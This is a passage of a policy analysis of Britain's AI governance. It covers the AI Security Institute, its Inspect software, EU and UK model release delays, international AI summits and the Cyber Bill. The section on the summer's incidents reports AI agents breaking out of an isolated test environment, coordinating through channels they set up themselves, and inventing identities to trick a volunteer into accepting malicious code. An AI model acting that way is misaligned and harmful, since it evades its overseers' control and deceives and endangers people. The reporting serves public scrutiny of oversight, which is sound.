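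Even as separate bodies, AISI and the regulator would have to decide which findings AISI passes on. Developers would treat the two as one if AISI sent the regulator everything, but if it sent nothing, the regulator might not learn about a dangerous model until after release. Parliament could require AISI to report only the most serious dangers, and give developers a short period to fix lesser flaws first. This threshold would be hard to write because AISI often cannot tell how serious a flaw is until it has tested the repair.

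A second body would also need technical staff, and few people can test frontier models. Britain could limit the duplication by letting AISI do the testing and giving the regulator a smaller team to interpret the results. The regulator would need lawyers and investigators too, but they are much easier to find.

Labour assumed in its 2024 manifesto that a law and a strong institute could coexist. AISI was already seven months old when the party promised binding rules. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks the case for the promise has grown stronger since, because in 2024 it relied heavily on abilities that models did not yet have. If Britain had stayed in the EU, enforcement would automatically have been separate from testing, because the Commission would have enforced the duties on general-purpose models and AISI could have gone on testing them by agreement.

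### Inspect

AISI also influences how other organisations test models through Inspect, free software that it released in 2024 for anyone to use. The three main parts of an Inspect test are a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model tackles them, including any tools it may use, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on models from several companies, or change the tools and see how much the score rises. Another laboratory can rerun the code to check the result.

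Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. DSIT is describing its own work when it calls Inspect "an international reference point", but the adoption abroad partly supports that description. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, companies and developers, if the government keeps paying for it. That would lower the cost of starting a testing firm and give British firms an advantage, since they could recruit people who already know the software.

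Other institutes can use Inspect without any developer's consent, and the US government cannot stop them from using it by asking American companies to withhold their models. However, its influence is narrower than a regulator's, because it provides a common way to run and record tests but leaves its users to decide which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept. A British law would not have prevented AISI from publishing the software, and a British regulator could have used it from its first day.

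## Whether lighter rules brought new models to Britain sooner

A developer that dislikes a country's law can launch its models there late, or never. Such delays are a drawback of regulation, and developers can threaten them when bargaining with governments. If lighter rules brought new models to Britain much sooner than to the EU, ministers would have a better reason to keep those rules and more reason to worry that tightening them would delay launches.

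### How often models arrived late

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers counted a model as late if it reached the EU or UK after the US. They also counted models that never arrived, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

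| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases that came late or never | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The ranking in the last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and people in the EU could not use it on Anthropic's website until May. But European software companies could build products on it from the first day, because Anthropic opened its programming interface in the EU and the United States at the same time.

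GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release. It apparently counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three presumably had no clear main cause.

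GovAI measures delays from the US release, so if EU law made a developer postpone a launch everywhere, the model would reach all three markets on the same day and GovAI would record no delay. This could matter for the AI Act because developers usually train and test one model for the whole world.

### Whether four in a hundred is a large gap

About 93 of every 100 releases reached Britain at the same time as the United States, and about 89 reached the EU at the same time. The difference comes to about 15 releases over eight years, or roughly two a year. It looks larger in relative terms, because a release was more than one and a half times as likely to arrive late or never in the EU as in Britain.

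The gap that matters for frontier AI safety is smaller than the average. Meta's gap was about 11 points, so the combined gap for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic must have been less than four. Those three are the only developers whose models AISI is confirmed to have tested before release. The percentages also count a minor update the same as a model that leads the field, and Britain never waited for the leading model.

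GovAI also found that delays became less common over time, and it found none in the EU or Britain for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that delays fell because companies had built up their legal teams and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. It adds that American security restrictions may by then have become the greater barrier for Europeans.

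Some of the gap may be due to language rather than law, since a developer can launch in Britain in English alone, while a full European launch requires many languages. A few decisions at Meta could also account for much of the gap, because one decision can hold back several related models.

### Why data protection law gets most of the blame

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began to apply in May 2018, a month before GovAI's data begin. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the 96 months in the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Act could therefore have caused most of the earlier delays only if companies acted in anticipation of it, and GovAI found no strong evidence that it caused any.

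The pattern of delays also suggests that data protection was a cause. The main difficulty was training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models, which makes sense because a photograph or voice recording can identify someone directly.

The lack of a British AI law cannot explain much of the gap between British and EU release dates. A British copy of the AI Act would have added no enforceable duties on these models during the period. Data protection rules caused most of the delays, and Britain had kept those rules after Brexit as the UK GDPR, which is probably why it had delays too.

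GovAI attributes the difference mainly to EU regulators, who enforced the law more aggressively than British regulators and were slower to clarify it. For example, in June 2024 Meta paused its plans in both places to train models on its users' public posts, after regulators raised concerns. It announced that September that it would go ahead in Britain, but did not announce the same for the EU until April 2025.

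The clearest example of a delay is Google's chatbot Bard, which opened to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU on 13 July, almost four months later. Google had planned an EU launch for June, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main data regulator in the EU, objected that it had received no detailed briefing and no assessment of the privacy risks, Silicon Republic reported. By the July launch, Google had given users more information and more control over their data, including a way to opt out of some uses, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Google also agreed to send the regulator a review after three months.

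A researcher could reasonably attribute this delay to regulation, because Google would have launched earlier without the law, or to poor preparation, because Google told the regulator about the launch only days in advance and without the documents the regulator expected. This ambiguity is one reason to treat the figure of 56 as approximate.

In October 2026 Britain's data protection regulator, now called the Information Commission, announced commitments from the largest model developers to improve how they handle personal data. It also published its expectations of companies that build generative AI. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson compares these expectations with the EU's guidance and finds the two broadly aligned, though they differ in the documents they require and in how they treat especially sensitive data.

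Brexit itself may have helped Britain get some models sooner. Under the EU's version of the law, one national authority takes the lead on a company's activities across the Union. If Britain had stayed, the Irish regulator's questions about Bard could have delayed the British launch as well. Outside the EU, the British regulator could settle such questions on its own timetable. But a British regulator inside the EU might have persuaded its counterparts to give companies clearer answers sooner.

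### What the AI Act might change

The absence of delays in early 2026 suggests that the AI Act's duties did not drive developers away while nobody could enforce them, though fines and recalls might. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI's researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers. Their data end two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the study cannot settle whether a British law with enforceable penalties would delay models.

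Developers may also respond to EU rules by releasing models there without fully complying. When enforcement of the duty to publish a training-data summary began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many providers had published nothing. Published summaries often left out obvious details, such as which version of a common web dataset the provider had used. If the missing summaries belong to models on sale in the EU, their developers chose to break the rule rather than leave the market. That choice is riskier now that the Commission can impose fines.

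### Models and features

Many of the delays Europeans complain about involve products built on a model, and the model itself may already be available there. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported in 2025 that Meta's assistant had reached WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in the EU 18 months later than in the United States. Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions above the search results, had arrived nine months late and in only eight member states.

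The delays may also have had different legal causes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) connected Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to treat rivals fairly and has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's case suggests that a law can affect launches before its requirements apply, since none of the AI Act's bans or duties applied in 2024.

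In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, its new assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said that regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. EU users would still get Siri AI on Mac computers and Apple's headset. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about access to frontier models, although stories like it make the EU look cut off from AI.

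Britain's lighter rules did not always bring products there sooner either. According to a January 2025 commentary in Fortune (2025), OpenAI's video generator Sora, launched the month before, was still unavailable in both the EU and Britain. GovAI's percentages probably exclude Sora because it is not a language model.

### Withholding as pressure on governments

Companies have a reason to blame the law for a delay even when they have other motives, because voters who miss a popular product may press their government to relax the law. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe that American companies slow their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI based its judgements on public sources, so if companies exaggerated the role of regulation, its count may reflect some of that exaggeration.

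Meta was unusually direct in 2024 when it announced that it would release a new version of its Llama model, able to handle images as well as text, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out that this would also affect European companies, since Meta offered its models under an open licence. Meta may well have faced real legal uncertainty, but the announcement also put pressure on regulators by giving European businesses that wanted the model a reason to complain to them.

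The Commission did not give way to Apple. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", since nothing in the Digital Markets Act stops a company from introducing new products. He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). The EU has been more flexible on data protection. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would change data rules to make AI easier to develop in Europe, and was before the European Parliament in mid-2026. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, takes this as a sign that the EU knows its rules hold AI back. Delayed launches may have contributed to the proposal, though European companies wanted simpler rules for their own reasons.

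Withholding a model is expensive for the developer too. Developers recover much of a model's huge training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, according to the policy writer Dean Ball, who was criticising American limits on releases (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a model earned its money evenly over six months, a 71-day delay would cost the developer nearly two-fifths of the model's potential earnings in that market. Keeping a model off the market may not free the developer from the AI Act either, because the Act can cover models that a company uses only internally (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

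The business secretary's fear that Britain could lose models by legislating alone has some basis. A developer would lose much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, and GovAI's figures show that developers did sometimes hold models back from Britain, mostly for regulatory reasons. Yet even under the GDPR, with its heavy fines, 93% of releases reached Britain on time. If Britain only required developers to let AISI test a few models, it would probably lose few releases, unless the tests regularly ran past the planned launch date.

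### What a delay does for safety

GovAI recorded when models became available, but not how safe they were or whether anyone used the waiting time to test them. A delay can spare people an untested product and give a regulator time to obtain changes, as the Irish regulator did with Bard. Consumer and privacy groups told TechRepublic that developers should have to meet such standards before they sell their products. But Google's changes to Bard concerned personal data and would not have stopped anyone from using it to write malicious software.

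Delaying a model's release in one region does little against the main dangers in frontier AI safety. A criminal in any country where the model is on sale can use it to attack a hospital in Germany, while the hospital's security staff may have to wait for it. The delay protects Germans mainly from the harms of using the model themselves, such as bad medical advice or a leak of private conversations. It can also hold back protective products. Taylor Wessing quote a Meta vice-president who complained that European regulation could slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools".

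The effect also depends on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of models with downloadable weights, recommends recording separate dates for when a developer announces a model, opens it online and publishes its weights, and for when particular groups can use it. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, opened its Kimi K3 model online in July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Members of the public in the EU waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, but a security company with programmers could use the model without waiting. The delay therefore probably did little to hinder European defenders, and Britain's earlier access to the web app gave British defenders little advantage over them.

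## Whether standing apart helped Britain coordinate other countries

A model trained in California can reach users around the world within hours, so Britain's safety depends partly on what other governments ask of developers. Since 2023, British ministers have tried to broker agreement among those governments. They often present Britain's position outside both the EU and the rivalry between the United States and China as an advantage.

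### Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. The text set no limits, tests or deadlines, and left each country to write its own policies.

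Sunak had invited China against the advice of some in his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. China's signature on the summit's declaration was the main diplomatic success, since no earlier declaration on AI safety had both American and Chinese support. But China took no part in the smaller session on testing the next day, so it had agreed that frontier AI could be dangerous without agreeing to any arrangement for checking it. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU backed the testing text.

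The summit had two lasting results. The US government announced its own safety institute that week, and in April 2024 the two institutes signed the partnership that led to their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI.

Neither result required Britain to be outside the EU or to lack an AI law. The EU signed the Bletchley declaration five weeks before it settled the main terms of the AI Act. France, an EU member, invited much the same governments to Paris 15 months after Bletchley. Britain's advantage in 2023 was that it moved first and already had a taskforce with money and researchers.

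### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI (a Chinese developer now called Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

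METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, so about 60% of the signatories had published one roughly on time. xAI's was only a draft, and Mistral AI and Zhipu had not published one. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check, because nobody has the authority to say a company has crossed its own limit. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the other signatories could do little when a company kept its promises late or only in part.

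Governments did worse at keeping their own commitments. At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. The Paris summit produced no common thresholds, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still put the lack of risk thresholds first among the gaps in Britain's own framework.

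At the Seoul summit, Britain helped persuade companies to promise safety frameworks. The idea lasted better in the rules of the EU and California, which gave officials a way to enforce the promise.

### A common account of the evidence

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit. Kyle (2025) sent the first full edition to Parliament on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit opened. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, because a yearly report went out of date too quickly, and a second full edition came out in February 2026.

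More than 100 independent experts wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, advised by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Britain commissioned the report and does much of the administrative work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine AISI staff in its secretariat, which AISI shares with Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec.

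The report reviews research on what models can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) points out, so governments with very different laws can support it. Australia, for example, publishes the update on its official website and names the Australians who contributed. But a government can endorse the report without changing anything.

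The first edition's panel included nominees from both the United States and China. The United States withheld its support from the second edition, according to a TIME story cited in the encyclopaedia entry *International AI Safety Report*. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a competing scientific panel on AI, in which countries that Britain had not invited to Bletchley also have a say.

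### The network of institutes

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their work on the science of AI safety. The United States chaired the first meeting of the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, represented by the AI Office.

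By the middle of 2025 the members had run three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried the same questions on Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out why different laboratories get different scores from the same model. Singapore led the second, which checked whether two models' safeguards worked as well in languages such as Swahili, Telugu and Korean as in English. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker in the other languages. The third test examined AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on hacking.

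These exercises are useful because the British institute can make little use of a Japanese test result if the two institutes measure differently. They are also modest, since the first two used models whose weights anyone could download, and none of the three is known to have included an unreleased frontier model. The members have not agreed to accept each other's results, and they have no procedure for acting together if one of them finds a dangerous capability.

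In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and doing the same for the network probably helped keep the Americans in. But coordinating the network did not entitle Britain to test American models, and nine months later the US government delayed AISI's testing.

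### Paris and after

France and India chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused to sign it.

A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied it was following Washington, and at the summit Britain did sign separate statements on sustainability and cyber security.

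Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris declaration had merit. The declaration covered catastrophic risk in much less depth than the Bletchley text, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity for that reason. But US Vice President JD Vance had objected in Paris to too much regulation. If Britain wanted a stronger text on security, siding with a government that wanted fewer rules was unlikely to help. Britain could have signed without accepting any legal duty and published its reservations. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the refusal could damage the country's credibility on safe AI.

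The focus of the summits was changing regardless of what Britain did. The first, at Bletchley, was called the "AI Safety Summit", the one in Paris was the "AI Action Summit", and India called its meeting in February 2026 the "AI Impact Summit". In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Narayan, just back from India, told a parliamentary committee that the central question there had been how to combine adoption and innovation with "trust, security and safety", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Many poorer countries had good reason to want this change, since they have more to lose from missing out on the technology than a country with its own frontier laboratory. But the change left less time to discuss the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley.

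By the summer of 2026 there were several competing meetings on AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the growing split between the two countries. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme when they met in France in June. Such a scheme might make it easier for Britain to get American models, but it would not help bring in China.

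### Working with the EU from outside

AISI and the AI Office meet through the network, but the AI Act may prevent closer cooperation. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" if the two sides have an arrangement to protect it. AISI is not a regulator, so it may not qualify to receive a developer's model report or incident notice from the Commission. A British regulator with a similar law would be more likely to qualify.

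Britain, the EU and the United States also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may choose how to deal with private companies.

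The convention does little for frontier safety because it leaves out national security and most research, and does not require testing models for dangerous capabilities. Signing it also did not resolve the problems in Britain's own law. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the British legal position "patchy and confused" and criticised it for letting developers pass liability to the companies and public bodies that used their systems.

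British institutions had more influence on the Code of Practice. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and several who worked on the safety chapter had British connections. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a researcher at Cambridge, had helped set up AISI while a government adviser, and Alexander Zacherl had worked there. Marta Ziosi was at Oxford, and Markus Anderljung was at GovAI. Bengio chaired one of the groups, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists his deputy there, Daniel Privitera, as a special adviser to the chair.

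This helps explain why the Code covers many of the dangers that AISI tests for. But the experts served as individuals, and British ministers could not instruct them. Most would have been just as available to the AI Office if Britain had stayed in the EU.

EU membership would have given Britain votes. Before Brexit, Britain elected 73 of the 751 members of the European Parliament and had about an eighth of the EU's population, which counts in the Council, where national governments vote. Those votes could have mattered in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of large models instead of stricter binding rules. Blocking a law in the Council requires at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three had about 47% but needed a fourth government.

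They might have found a fourth country elsewhere if they had pressed the matter, but in December they accepted a compromise. Still, Sunak's government opposed early legislation and would have been a natural ally. A British vote in 2023 could easily have weakened the duties on frontier developers that now indirectly protect British users. Losing its vote reduced Britain's influence, but that influence would not necessarily have made frontier AI safer.

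### The claim to be an honest broker

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told reporters on the eve of his first speech to the UN General Assembly that September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China and AISI's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri had made a similar argument about AISI.

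Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly how Britain would lead "in a changing world" (*PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that he listed Britain's alliance with the United States, its links with Europe, China, India and Brazil, its seat on the UN Security Council, and its membership of the Commonwealth and of the CPTPP, a trade pact among mostly Pacific countries. He also said the decade since the Brexit vote had given Britain a unique perspective, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026).

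CPTPP membership is the only item on that list that required Brexit, since EU members cannot join trade pacts on their own. Britain already had the rest while it was in the EU, when its links with Europe were closer.

Critics say that a country without rules has little to offer when negotiating them. A Commons committee warned in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) that if Britain waited, the EU's law could become the standard and be hard to displace. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later proposed a narrow bill on frontier safety that would also help bring other countries' rules closer together. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a Lords committee thought that ministers had taken too narrow a view of AI safety, and that Britain would lose international influence unless it did more to seize AI's opportunities and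 deal with more immediate risks.

Critics are right that Britain had no frontier law for other countries to copy, but several countries did copy the institute. Japan, Canada and South Korea set up their own within about a year of the Bletchley summit, and Australia announced one in 2025. South Korea has since passed a general AI law and remained in the network. A British law would therefore have given other countries something else to copy without making the institute any harder to copy.

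The second criticism is that Britain follows Washington too closely to be a neutral broker. Their signatures give this some support.

| Text | Britain | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley text on testing (November 2023) | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Took no part |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
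| Council of Europe convention (September 2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris declaration (February 2025) | Refused | Refused | Signed | Signed |

Britain and the United States made the same choice all five times. The first four are little evidence that Britain follows the United States, because the EU made the same choice. The Paris summit was the only time Britain had to choose between the United States and the EU, and it sided with the United States. But a year later Britain kept running the *International AI Safety Report* after the United States had withdrawn its support, so it does not always follow the United States.

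Burnham's visit to New York showed the difficulty of coordinating other countries. He promised to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach to AI. He proposed global standards and announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Two days later, news broke that Washington had asked American developers to withhold their new models from AISI.

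A close ally of Washington can carry messages and may win small concessions. But Beijing is less likely to see it as a neutral chair, and the alliance helps little when Washington does not want an agreement. Britain also has rivals for the role. The day before Burnham's speech, Norway and Finland launched a call for international control of AI that more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. They asked for mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland, Germany and Ireland are all subject to the AI Act, which evidently did not stop them from seeking international controls as well.

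### A convention in 2027

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, from the United States at a summit in Miami. The group includes China, India and the EU, so it covers nearly all frontier developers, but it cannot make law.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. He announced it to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026, after AISI had warned him in a letter that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good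 and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

At the same session, Burnham said the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, noting that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that the proposal had come partly from talks with the laboratories, some of which were worried themselves.

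The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, wants a stronger agreement and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention is normally a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it, whereas leaders can ignore a compact they have agreed in a communiqué.

A treaty in one year would be very fast. Negotiators needed about two years for the Council of Europe convention, which avoided national security and let countries decide how to treat companies. A frontier convention would have to address both. It would also have to define the models it covered and give countries a way to check that each other's laboratories were complying. The network's joint tests are a start on the technical part of checking compliance, but China does not belong to the network.

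Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part. According to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), this will be hard because Britain has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable, while also dealing with disagreements at home.

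If the two superpowers refuse, Britain could begin with a smaller group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and the EU together would be a market no developer could easily leave, which answers the ministers' objection that Britain is too small to legislate alone.

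Those partners would probably ask what Britain itself required. Breese described a government that claims world leadership on AI rules while struggling to agree how far its own should go. Ministers planned to seek an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes the negotiation harder, because Burnham would be asking other countries to accept incident reporting and independent checks when British law required neither of frontier developers.

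## Britain's move towards binding powers in late 2026

In October 2026 British ministers proposed adding their first statutory powers over AI developers to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, or Cyber Bill. The Bill updates 2018 regulations that protect essential services against cyber-attack. Those regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would add data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" whose failure could stop an essential service. Any company it covers would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

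All these duties fall on organisations that an attacker might disable or break into. The Bill originally placed no duties on a company merely for building a model that could carry out the attack.

### Ministers resist adding AI companies

Members of both Houses had been trying to get AI into the Bill for months. On 5 February 2026 the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that a company reporting an incident should say whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way that was new to its sector. His text, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), also covered near misses, in which someone had prevented the effects of a new kind of failure. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP tabled in June, would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. In July MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats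 from AI, lawmakers warn* reported that senior parliamentarians thought the Bill did not deal with AI effectively.

A minister defended the Bill's narrow scope in Parliament, saying "We regulate only where we must", in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. Peers took the Bill through Grand Committee, where they debate amendments but do not vote, on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Beeban Kidron, who had signed the letter to Google DeepMind the year before, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the Bill covers. She explained in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) that she was testing whether the definition included large language models and chatbots. Lord Birt's amendment, in a list also published by UK Parliament, would have covered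 anyone who creates software for distribution, which could have included model developers. Ministers declined to bring AI companies into the Bill.

Peers were also asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the objection that British firms would still depend too heavily on foreign technology. A more basic limit is that ministers could shut down a data centre in Britain, but not one in Virginia running a model that was attacking a British hospital.

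On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another incident, hundreds of agents had set up their own channels and coordinated for several days. Some of the incidents happened during AISI's own tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project.

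Narayan's response contained no new powers over developers. He offered £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents with AI agents. He also said the government would consider whether to strengthen its cyber guidance and a planned code of practice.

He argued that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, but said the organisations whose systems the agents reached had met their own countries' cyber security standards. The failures of control therefore lay with the testers, which the Cyber Bill did not regulate. Stricter duties on hospitals and power companies might limit the damage from the next runaway agent, but would not make the laboratory running it more careful.

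### The October announcement

Five weeks later, Narayan took a different position in a written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), telling MPs that Britain could not "rely solely" on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. The government was now considering how the Cyber Bill could deal with AI-enabled attacks and with loss of control, where autonomous systems escape human oversight. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses, a subject Spencer had raised eight months earlier.

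Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but did not propose a power to stop developers who did so anyway. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. There was little to assess at that point, because ministers had promised only to consider and explore changes to the Bill.

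The summer's incidents cannot fully explain the change, because Narayan already knew about them when he proposed only guidance in September. Since then, the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from AISI, which showed how little the voluntary agreements guaranteed. In his 12 October speech, Narayan also mentioned "extraordinary predictions" in recent weeks from AI companies and their employees, and said the government had to take such warnings extremely seriously. Either development, or the pressure from peers, could have persuaded ministers, who have not said which mattered most.

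The government still pursued cooperation. In the same written statement, Narayan confirmed that British officials had worked with developers and the US government to keep AISI's access to unreleased models, and that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The prime minister's new AI taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, would lead the wider work. Vallance's 2023 review had warned against regulating too early.

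### What the amendment would let ministers do

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), a critic of the powers, gives the fullest account of them in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith writes that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require them to test their models, and could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply.

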